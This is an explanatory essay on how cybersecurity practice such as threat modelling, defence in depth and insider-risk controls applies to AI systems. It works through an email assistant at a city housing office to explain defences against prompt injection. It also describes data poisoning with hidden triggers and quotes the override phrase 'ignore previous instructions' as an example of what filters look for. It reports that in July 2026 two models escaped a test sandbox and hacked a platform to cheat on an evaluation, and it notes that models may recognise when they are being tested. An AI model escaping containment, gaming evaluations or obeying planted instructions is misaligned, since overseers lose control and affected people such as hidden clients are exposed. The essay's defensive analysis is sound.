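# How cybersecurity expertise informs assessments of AI risk and international security

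## What security specialists do and why AI policymakers consult them

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, change or disable them. International security is a separate, older field that studies war, deterrence and how states threaten and reassure one another. Since about 2023, governments have asked specialists in both fields to help judge how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems are and how much to trust the companies that build them.

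AI policymakers consult security specialists partly because AI now resembles the internet of the late 1990s, a period the security field has already been through. In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation for US decision-makers, experts recall that people connected computers faster than they learned to secure them. Capability was easy to measure and demonstrate, but security was hard to quantify. It took serious break-ins to produce safer programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The parallel is incomplete, though, because generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) comes without clear guarantees about its behaviour, and even expert users cannot always predict what it will do.

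### Basic vocabulary

An example from a car dealership can explain most of the terms. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) retells a story from a computer-security student who collected her car after a service by giving the attendant only her surname. Most customers would be pleased, but the student wondered whether anyone who knew her surname could have driven the car away.

The dealership's practice is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. An *exploit* is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. At the dealership, an exploit might be to overhear a name in the waiting room, come back when a different clerk is on the desk, and ask for the keys. The person who does this is the *attacker*.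 A vulnerability can go unused for years if nobody has both an exploit and a reason to use it.

The owner could ask for identification, install a barrier that opens only once the invoice is paid, and put a tracker in the car. That would be *defence in depth*, which means using several independent layers of protection so that the whole system does not fail if one layer does.

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists largely of *model weights*, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Researchers at RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, explained why weights are attractive to steal by comparing the costs of training and running a model at the time. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini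 Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. A thief avoids the cost of training, along with any restrictions and monitoring that the developer has put around the model.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose the dealership's customer has an agent that books the service, pays and arranges collection. A stranger might trick that agent into releasing the car. A thief might use an agent to call every dealership in town. Or, if the customer tells the agent to get the car back by noon and the desk is closed, the agent might use a trick that nobody asked for to get the car released.

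### Four questions that people run together

Each of those possibilities belongs to a different question, and the effect on relations between states makes a fourth.

Cybersecurity experience applies most directly to attacks on AI systems themselves, including theft of model weights. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) collected early examples of audio that a speech-recognition system registers as words but a person does not, and of images that three different neural networks misread after researchers changed a single pixel. Dempsey argued that such flaws are in key ways a subset of ordinary cyber vulnerabilities, because models are software, and that the existing channels for reporting and repairing software flaws should cover them.

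**Attacks by people using AI.** People can use AI to attack other people or their computers. In *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, Komaitis (2026) cites Google's disclosure that hackers used AI to find and weaponize a previously unknown software flaw in an attempt to bypass two-factor authentication. Defenders can use the same tools, but the National Academies experts expect attackers to gain more in the near term. They think sustained investment could later shift the balance towards defenders.

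When an AI system itself breaks into computers, no person has chosen the target, and there is nobody to arrest or deter. In February 2025 the British government told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the incidents of July 2026 gave investigators real cases to work on. A security specialist can reconstruct how such a system got in. Explaining why it tried is harder, because the usual motives of human intruders, money or orders, may not apply.

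Governments have to decide who was behind an attack and how to respond. Komaitis argues that automation makes both harder, because attackers delegate more decisions to machines and tools once confined to a few states become widely available.

A single event can raise all of these problems. For example, a foreign agency could steal a model's weights, use the model to attack a power company, and lose track of an agent that keeps spreading. The victim's government would then have to work out how much of the damage was deliberate. The problems would still need different remedies. Better security for the weights would have prevented the theft, but it wouldn't help resolve the diplomatic crisis, and an adviser who is an expert in that security may only be guessing about the crisis.

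### Who the specialists are

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts about how to protect model weights. Six were information-security specialists from national security agencies, and six came from the security industry. Fourteen were senior staff at companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and eight of those worked in security. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats, meaning employees who steal or sabotage. RAND reports that these experts sometimes disagreed significantly. The list has no category for scholars of international relations, which was reasonable for a study of theft. But these experts know different things, and a minister who asks only for "a security expert" could get any of them.

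Practitioners who defend networks routinely deal with false alerts and with repairs that might stop something like the payroll system. According to the National Academies, checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing repairs are hard to speed up because they require several teams and some care. This experience makes defenders good judges of how quickly a warning can lead to protection. But they mostly see attacks on their own networks, and of those, only the ones they detect.

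Offensive researchers find weaknesses in systems by attacking them with permission. A group authorised to do this is called a *red team*. One such researcher is Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic. According to *Nicholas Carlini*, a short profile from the research training programme MATS, he studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models". That phrase covers two of the four questions. Researchers like Carlini can confidently tell a policymaker that an attack is possible because they have carried it out, but a demonstration cannot establish how often criminals will attempt it.

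Former intelligence and cyber officials know what states do when they want something badly, including operations that never became public. The acknowledgements in RAND's report name Chris Inglis, formerly the US national cyber director, and Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser. RAND relied on testimony of this kind for a few advanced methods of attack. It had no public evidence that they had been used, but accepted the word of several experts that real cases existed. That may well have been right, since leaving the methods out would have made the defences look better than they were. However, outsiders cannot check such testimony, and officials' inside knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave their posts.

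Scholars of international security study past crises, treaties and arms competitions, but few have handled a computer intrusion. They can describe how governments have interpreted ambiguous acts, such as whether they saw a discovered spy as ordinary espionage or as preparation for war. They have few cases to draw on, and nearly all predate capable AI.

### Habits of mind

Schneier described a "security mindset" of thinking about how things can be made to fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, offered a more precise distinction, that engineers mostly prepare for failures nobody intends, such as those caused by a flood or a lightning strike, while security people prepare for failures somebody has planned.

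Intelligent opponents also adapt to defenses. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces this process in spam. When filters learned to look for suspicious words, spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the message inside a picture. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A bridge that has survived a hundred storms will probably survive the next one, but a spam filter's record is less reassuring because spammers can learn from each campaign it blocks. Security specialists therefore distrust average scores. The paper describes two hypothetical classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The one that is more accurate on ordinary inputs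 fails sooner as an attacker's changes grow stronger, so a designer who expects attacks may sensibly choose the less accurate one.

Security specialists also assess the whole system, because an attacker needs only one unguarded way in. Companies adopted machine learning to catch new kinds of attack, but Biggio and Roli write that it can itself become "the weakest link in the security chain". For a chatbot, the system includes the filters around the model, its users' accounts, the tools it can operate and the staff who can access the weights. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request in a laboratory test, an assessor learns little about what happens after a thief copies the weights and retrains the model to comply.

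Security specialists also expect some defences to fail. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. They therefore suggest layering defences, with a model trained to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring.

It is easy to overestimate how much protection several layers of defence provide. Suppose that three layers each stop nine attempts in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. If the same disguise fools every layer, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even when failures are unrelated, a patient attacker who makes a thousand varied attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A specialist who hears of "three layers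 of protection" will therefore want to know whether one trick defeats them all and how many attempts an attacker gets. For similar reasons, a minister can say that protection will probably fail without meaning that it is worthless. Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* that Kanishka Narayan did roughly that for the United Kingdom in October 2026.

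Because defences sometimes fail, security specialists also plan for recovery. In ordinary computing, this means keeping backups and spare systems and rehearsing whom to call. These preparations work less well for AI. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a backup doesn't help when a model's weights have spread across the internet, because nobody can retrieve them. RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. Recovery from such a leak has to involve repairing whatever the model could be used to attack.

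These habits have a drawback. Cahalan added that it is often better to listen to the engineer than to the security specialist, since natural or freak failures can be far more common than malicious ones. People trained to imagine the worst are good at identifying worst cases, including unlikely ones.

### How security specialists came into AI governance

Researchers were fooling machine-learning systems long before ministers took an interest. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that changing a few words could get an email past a simple spam filter while leaving it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. The field drew wide attention only in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers misidentify photographs by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject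 from the previous two years, and they complained that this newer work was rediscovering what earlier researchers had explored.

Schneier's phrase spread separately. The online forum LessWrong has a page called *Security Mindset* that presents Schneier's words alongside a 2017 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. By 2021, AI security had become a policy topic. Dempsey wanted the US cybersecurity agency to state that its binding rules on reporting flaws covered AI, and complained that AI was "late to the cybersecurity party".

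Britain's security services were involved in the government's work on advanced AI almost from the start. In 2023 the government set up a taskforce on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, Hogarth (2023) wrote that it was designed as it was because several of the risks touched national security and because, without neutral testers, the companies would be "marking their own homework". According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), three of the advisory board's seven members came from national security: the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; the deputy national security adviser; and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

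On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The membership of the 2023 board supports Hogarth's claim. But the same announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the renaming did settle which harms it would leave to others.

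In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI by the military and security services. It objected that the systems' own cyber vulnerabilities made such use a threat to national security. Komaitis worries more broadly that governments have often overstated security risks to justify control over the internet, and that a real danger from AI will make this habit harder to resist. These objections bear on who sets the institute's agenda, but they don't show that its testing is unsound.

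Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of the AI Security Institute in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and was succeeded by Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser and company founder, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A US executive order signed in June 2026 called for government access to the most capable models before their release. In October, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre backed a joint package of protections against AI risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In December, the centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes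 the risk calculus for all organisations".

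## Defining the system, the adversary and the harm

Two advisers can disagree about how risky a chatbot is because one is thinking of a teenager asking it for malware and the other of a foreign intelligence service stealing its weights. Security specialists try to avoid such misunderstandings by first writing a *threat model*, which describes what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, how an attack could happen and what its consequences could be.

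To produce a threat model, an analyst lists what needs protection, names the possible attackers and their means, traces the routes of attack, ranks the consequences, chooses defences, and records what those defences do not cover. Software companies do this routinely. Microsoft includes threat modelling among its assurance practices for AI services, alongside secure code analysis and penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break in. But a supplier does not know what a particular customer keeps in its files, so the customer has to model the threats too.

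### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a city housing office gives its 300 caseworkers an AI assistant that can read staff email and the case database. It answers questions such as "What has happened with this tenancy since March?" The answer appears only on the caseworker's screen.

The office first lists what it has to protect. It must keep clients' personal data private, especially the addresses of a few dozen clients who are hiding from violent former partners. It also needs its records to be correct, because caseworkers base decisions on them, and it needs the system to work on Monday morning. Security textbooks call these properties confidentiality, integrity and availability. Old email also tends to contain unexpected sensitive information, such as a password that somebody once sent to a colleague.

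The next step is to identify who might want any of this and what each of them can do at the start. A former partner looking for an address has a strong motive and perhaps no technical skill. A criminal gang may have bought a caseworker's password. A caseworker may be curious about a neighbour, or may take a bribe. The supplier's engineers may be able to see what the assistant reads. Anyone can send the office an email, which matters because it lets the former partner put text in front of the assistant without breaking into anything.

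To trace the routes, analysts draw how data moves through the system and mark each point where it passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The gang with the stolen password could already search one mailbox by hand. With the assistant, it can ask for every address marked confidential and get a list in a minute. The curious caseworker may also get further if the installers gave the assistant a single account that opens every case. The database would then refuse the caseworker's own request for the neighbour's file but grant the same request when it comes through the assistant. Programmers have called this fault the "confused deputy" since the 1980s. The former partner could send an email containing text that the assistant treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. If the assistant can only read, the most likely result is a false summary, for example that a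 client has withdrawn a complaint.

The office should still check that the assistant can only read. If the window that shows its answers also fetches pictures from the web, planted text could get the assistant to put a client's address in a picture link, and the caseworker's browser would send out the address when it requested the picture.

A rough ranking of consequences is enough at this stage, and numerical estimates of loss can come later. Disclosing a hidden address ranks highest because it could get somebody killed and nobody can undo it. A false summary ranks higher if caseworkers have stopped opening the original file before they make decisions. Losing the assistant for a morning ranks lowest because it is only an inconvenience.

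Each defence should then address a particular route of attack. The office can limit the assistant to the permissions of whoever is asking, which addresses the confused deputy problem. It can deny the assistant access to hidden addresses, though this would cause some inconvenience for the few people who need them. It can also make every summary link to its source emails, and raise an alarm when one account asks about 200 cases in an hour.

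The last step, recording the remaining risks, is the easiest to skip. A caseworker who is authorised to see a hidden address can still sell it, and none of these defences would stop that. The office should record this risk, because readers will otherwise take the document for a guarantee. It should also name the manager who accepted the risk and list the events that would require a new assessment, such as a new model or tool.

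### When the assistant can also send

Six months later, the office lets the assistant send messages, because caseworkers spend hours a week on routine replies. Most of the threat model has to change, even though the AI model is the same and testing it alone would give the same result as before.

The former partner benefits most. Previously, planted text could at worst mislead a caseworker or exploit a flaw in how the software displayed it. Now it can contain instructions for the assistant to find an address and email it to a stranger, with no member of staff involved. The gang benefits too, because a message from the office's own account is a good way to trick clients into paying "rent arrears". The office must therefore protect its reputation as well. Planted text could also spread if the assistant forwards it to colleagues whose own assistants read it.

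Even if nobody attacks, mistakes become more serious when the assistant can send letters itself. An error in a summary misinforms one caseworker, who may notice it. But a letter wrongly telling a tenant that her housing benefit has ended is an act of the office, possibly with legal effect, and an assistant that has misunderstood a rule could send three thousand of them in a morning.

One defence is to have a person check the assistant's drafts before sending them, but someone who approves 200 a day will soon stop reading them. Limits that do not depend on attention are more reliable. The mail server can restrict the assistant to addresses already on the case file, cap the number of messages per hour and hold each one for ten minutes. The office could also split the work between an assistant that reads outside mail but cannot send, and another that sends but has no access to outside mail.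 This is less convenient, and it fails if the reading assistant passes free text to the sending one.

In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) compares this kind of decision with practice in banking, where a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account because ability and delegated authority are separate matters that different people decide. Neely complains that a single click decides both in most AI deployments.

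### What published frameworks catch and miss

Even a careful team can overlook something when working through its own example, so specialists also compare their work with published frameworks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) sorts these frameworks into functional, lifecycle and threat-based approaches. The paper, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is aimed at developers of frontier models, but the housing office can use the same distinctions.

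A functional framework lists the jobs an organisation must do regardless of who attacks it. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework grouped them as identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, while its AI Risk Management Framework uses govern, map, measure and manage. With such a list, the housing office would quickly see that nobody is responsible for warning clients after a leak. Because the list isn't tied to a particular attack, it gives some protection against attacks that nobody has foreseen. Ee and colleagues warn, however, that users can find it hard to set priorities and to judge how well the activities cover the threats. The office, for example, could fill in every heading without considering the former partner's email.

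A lifecycle framework assigns tasks to each stage of a system's life, from design through release to monitoring. Software developers use it to "shift left", which means dealing with problems early, at the left of the project timeline. The office would find it much easier to keep hidden addresses away from the assistant before launch than to remove them afterwards. The approach can miss work that belongs to no single stage, such as governance or precautions against dishonest staff, and it covers little of what outsiders are doing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a recent version, in which the company aligned its internal AI standard more closely with its Security Development Lifecycle and added chapters that separate the duties of model developers from those of deployers.

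Threat-based frameworks catalogue what attackers do. The best known for AI is ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. It sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given moment) and techniques (how the attacker does it), following MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer intrusions. The housing office would learn about planted instructions from ATLAS if nobody on its team had heard of them. In 2023 Ee and colleagues found ATLAS a solid start but thought it covered too little of the risk specific to frontier models. It also covered only attacks on a model, so they wanted a companion catalogue of attacks that use a model against somebody else. They advised the companion catalogue's owners to consider restricting access, because attackers could use it too.

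They recommended that developers start with the functional approach, mainly because it was the most detailed at the time. As a trial, they applied the functional and lifecycle lists to the voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found considerable gaps in the promises, including in pre-release reviews that depend on risk assessment results and in monitoring and incident response after release.

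NIST and MITRE have since filled in some of the detail. In February 2024 NIST added a sixth function, govern, to the Cybersecurity Framework, and that July it published a profile that applies its AI framework to generative AI and lists twelve categories of risk. Ee and colleagues had also pointed out that NIST's catalogue of about 1,000 security controls had no equivalent for AI. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting that catalogue to several uses of AI, including agents. A preliminary NIST draft from December 2025 covers attacks that use AI as well as attacks on it. MITRE added techniques for attacking agents to ATLAS in 2025. All of this would help the housing office with planted instructions, but it would help less with a letter to the wrong J. Smith, because a catalogue of attackers' techniques doesn't cover mistakes.

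### The model as an insider

The office's first threat model treated the assistant as equipment that people might abuse. Once the assistant can read files, choose what to do and send messages, its position is roughly that of a new employee. Security specialists already classify people in that position as insiders, and some now propose classifying capable models the same way.

Microsoft's chief executive has made the most prominent case that firms should treat AI models as insider risks. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) notes that engineers can trace an ordinary program's misbehaviour to particular lines of code, but cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or weights. Companies are nonetheless giving models their most sensitive data and letting them take important actions. Models are not "necessarily malicious", he writes, but any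 capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

The controls should therefore sit outside the model. Nadella traces this to the 1970s information-security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. In the housing office, the mail server should decide where messages can go, rather than an instruction in the assistant's settings. The assistant should have its own account, so that the logs distinguish its actions from a caseworker's, and it should not be able to alter those logs. Someone on duty should be able to stop it halfway through a task.

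Nadella recommends using a second model to check the first, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", where one opaque model monitors another. Nadella also calls it non-negotiable that people can read a model's written reasoning, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make that reasoning reliably reflect what the model is doing.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice. Its *Achieving success with AI* (2026) promotes Agent 365, a product for observing, governing and managing agents, and argues that no customer should depend on a single model. Nadella's advice would still be sound if a rival sold the tools, but a buyer may also want an independent opinion.

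The comparison with employees is also imperfect. Employers rely on references, salaries, colleagues who notice odd behaviour and the threat of prosecution, none of which works on a model in the usual way. Unlike a dishonest caseworker, a flaw in a popular model is present in every office that uses it, and a supplier's update can change the model overnight. In other respects, a model is easier to manage than an employee. The office can record everything it does, test it on thousands of invented cases before giving it a real one, and revoke its access without facing an employment tribunal.

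The other half of the approach is to set rules for the model itself. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI family of models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to count any breach of conduct as a failure. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) examines the code more closely from the customer's side. The code ranks first, followed by the policies of the organisation deploying the model and then the user's preferences. Text in files, web pages and tool outputs has no authority by default, so a model that followed the code would ignore the former partner's planted instruction. Under the code, models should have minimum privileges, stop at an agreed point and fail at a task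 rather than commit a meaningful breach to complete it.

The housing office cannot yet rely on Microsoft's draft code of conduct. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not using the draft in training and planned a revised version for late 2026, which would guide its models from 2027. Hennis adds that the code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so the office would have to find out which model its assistant runs on. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of the supplier's intentions, not as a control.

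Even a code trained into the model would still be a statement of how the model should behave, and Nadella argues that customers should not have to depend on that. He says the best system is one that "enables us to trust the model the least". The two approaches work together as layers, so if the assistant obeys a planted instruction despite its code, the mail server can still block the message.

### Harm without an attacker

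Unlike most security specialists, safety engineers concentrate on unintended failures. They might go through a machine part by part, asking how each could fail and what would follow, or start from an accident and work back to the ordinary events that could combine to cause it. Security specialists use similar methods, but a threat model begins by naming an adversary, and some of the worst things that could happen at the housing office involve no adversary.

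Suppose the assistant summarises emails well in English but badly in Somali. It leaves out a mother's remark that damp is making her child ill, and the family waits another winter for a repair. No one has attacked the system, and no security alarm goes off because every action was within the rules, yet the error repeatedly affects clients who write in Somali. *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (Dempsey, 2023) anticipated part of this problem. A Stanford and Georgetown report that Dempsey co-signed treated AI security as part of cybersecurity, as Dempsey had in 2021, but observed that AI vulnerabilities may resemble algorithmic bias more than ordinary software bugs, and urged security staff to consult researchers who study bias. The report also warned against giving existing security teams responsibility for AI without extra training and resources.

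A model whose aims are unknown poses a different problem. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked the code-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. An analyst who had listed only criminals, spies and disgruntled staff as adversaries would have missed the models being tested.

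One solution is to leave motive out and consider only what the model could do with the access it has. Nadella similarly recommends assuming from the start that a model is compromised and containing it. The assumption is prudent, but it makes possible attacks harder to rank. Analysts normally set aside many attacks because nobody with the means has a reason to carry them out. They cannot do this without some view of the model's aims, and a very capable model with broad access could carry out a great many attacks. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it would be for a person if the model can tell when it is being tested. Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", which is getting a model to have the aims its makers intend. That is reasonable for a company deciding what permissions to grant this year, but not for a government deciding whether anyone should build a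 more capable model.

Defenders of the security approach can reasonably reply that many of their measures work whatever causes the harm. A rule that the assistant may write only to addresses on the case file blocks the former partner's trick, a slip that would have sent a medical letter to a stranger, and a model's own decision to email a journalist. The cap on messages per hour limits the harm from a fraud and from a misunderstood rule equally. This is why Nadella can put mistakes and compromise in the same sentence, and why an office should install the controls even if it cannot say which worries it more.

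The reply is weaker when the assistant causes harm while acting within its permissions. Restricting recipients would not have helped the Somali-speaking family, because the assistant was doing a task the office had allowed, but doing it badly. To find that failure, someone has to check a sample of summaries in each language against the original emails. Security measures can also cause accidents. If an alarm freezes the assistant's account on the night of a flood, the office may be unable to tell tenants where to go. Containment protects against a wayward model only while the model cannot get past the barrier, and in July the barrier did not hold.

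## Finding, reporting and repairing weaknesses in AI systems

A threat model lists attacks that might work. Somebody then has to find out which ones do, tell the people who can repair the weakness, and make sure the repair reaches everyone who runs the system. The software industry has done this for about thirty years, and AI developers have borrowed many of its methods. These methods work well for the software around a model but less well for the model itself.

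### How a model's weaknesses differ from software bugs

Suppose a shop's website shows each invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number, and a customer who changes the last digit sees a stranger's invoice. This happens because a programmer forgot to make the site check who was asking. Anyone who repeats the step gets the same result. A programmer can add the check in an afternoon and test that it works, and the job clearly belongs to whoever maintains the website.

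The shop's chatbot might normally refuse to write abusive messages, but write one when a customer puts the request inside a long story. The refusals come from training, which adjusted billions of numbers until the model usually refused, so the exception doesn't come from something a programmer left out, and nobody can point to the numbers responsible for it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, contrast such failures with common software vulnerabilities, which tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes.

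The chatbot's failure may also be hard to reproduce. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same story may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The supplier can also replace the model without telling the shop. A report that names only "Claude" doesn't help Anthropic much, because the company offers Claude in several versions and modes, through its own website and inside other firms' products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that most forms for reporting AI flaws collect little more than the model's name.

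To repair the chatbot, the developer can train it on more examples of the trick or add a filter. Either fix might block this story but not a different one, and further training can change how the model responds to other requests. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, but Sinha and colleagues report little progress in making the classifiers robust.

If the shop rents the model, it cannot do this work itself, but it can limit what the chatbot can do, report the problem and wait for a fix. If the developer has published the weights, the shop can retrain its own copy, but the developer cannot repair everyone else's.

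These are differences of degree. Security specialists have some experience with faults they cannot remove, although such faults are the exception in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a family of flaws in the design of modern processors, and to the protocol used to route traffic between internet networks, which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. The industry manages both by patching particular exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence.

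### Why prompt injection resists repair

Many specialists first understood prompt injection, the technique the former partner could use against the housing office, by comparing it with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. An early website might have built a command such as "find the customer named ..." by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor could then type something that ended the name and began a new command, which the database would carry out.

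Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote about that comparison in December 2025 because he thought it was misleading his colleagues. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeatedly predicts the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a candidate's CV. If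 the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives that sentence in the same sequence as the recruiter's request.

Developers label the CV as data and train models to give priority to instructions from the proper source. These measures make attacks harder but do not fully prevent them. To score the CV, the model must let it influence the answer, and the model has only learned tendencies for separating useful influence from harmful influence. A database enforces the distinction with a rule that the visitor's text cannot alter.

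David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy problem, which programmers can fix in ordinary software by checking whose request the program is carrying out. He argues that they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging.

His advice assumes that an attack will succeed. If a model reads text from strangers and can use a tool, the designer should ask what would happen if a stranger had direct access to that tool. Ordinary software, which does not follow instructions embedded in the text, should then limit what the system can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading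 a stranger's email would lose access to the tools that a stranger should not control, much as the housing office uses one assistant to read messages and another to send them.

He is wary of filters that search for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends keeping detailed logs, since attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts to use a tool may reveal them. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A language model may be the wrong technology for a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk.

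David C bases this argument on how language models currently work, and he presents his conclusion as likely, not certain. A different kind of model might separate instructions from data, but an organisation choosing a system this year can't count on that. Following his advice does little harm if he turns out to be wrong. The main drawback is lost convenience, because much of an assistant's appeal is that it can read a message from outside and act on it. The history of SQL injection suggests many organisations will choose convenience. Websites went through a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults spread, even though that problem had a complete technical solution.

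### Poisoned data and ordinary bugs

Prompt injection happens while a system is running. In *data poisoning*, an attacker interferes much earlier, by planting material in the data a model learns from. The poisoned model may work normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a classifier might identify every photograph correctly except those containing a small mark the attacker chose.

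Poisoning is hard to detect afterwards, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test. The model's owner can try to prevent poisoning by recording where training data came from and checking that nobody has altered it. If prevention fails, the surest repair is to retrain the model on clean data, which may be extremely expensive for a large model. A company that downloaded the model can only replace it, and must first learn that it is compromised.

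The software that loads, runs and connects a model can also have flaws, and these are much more familiar. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of "pickle", a common format for saving data in the Python programming language. Opening a pickle file can run code hidden inside it, so a stranger's model file can take over the computer that loads it. The danger comes from the file format and not from the numbers that make up the model, though it looks like an attack by the model. Saving the same numbers in a safer format removes the danger.

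An organisation that downloads a model therefore needs an ordinary security team to examine the file and the programs around it, and people who understand machine learning to examine the model's behaviour. Even people with that knowledge may miss a well-hidden trigger.

### Is AI security a part of cybersecurity?

If most of the trouble lay in the surrounding software, governments could hand AI security to the institutions that already deal with software flaws. Jim Dempsey and his Stanford colleague Andrew Grotto argued in 2021 that AI flaws are largely a subset of cyber vulnerabilities, which leads to the same policy. Dempsey noted that rules that already cover AI should not need to mention it, but people had treated AI as exempt for so long that many would not realise the rules applied. He and Grotto therefore recommended that the rules name AI explicitly, at least in the short run.

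There are good practical reasons for this view. An attacker who wants a company's data will take the easiest route, whether that is through the model or a badly configured server. A separate AI security office might study the model and miss the server. At a workshop in 2022, Dempsey asked experts from industry and government whether attacks on working AI systems were more than a theoretical concern. They agreed that the danger was real, but some added that digital systems had so many other weaknesses that attackers did not yet need to target the AI. Sinha and colleagues add that security institutions have already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, and that expanding them again would be quicker and cheaper than building new ones.

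Supporters of separate institutions argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from conventional software. They want dedicated centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws, and reward schemes with their own rules. They worry that applying cybersecurity practices to AI would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. Security specialists conventionally ask whether someone can breach a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to stop eating may have leaked nothing, been tampered with by nobody and run without interruption, yet most people would want the developer to hear about it. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" more broadly, for conditions that allow a system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects,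 whether or not anyone intends harm. This definition covers many problems that a network administrator would not know how to handle.

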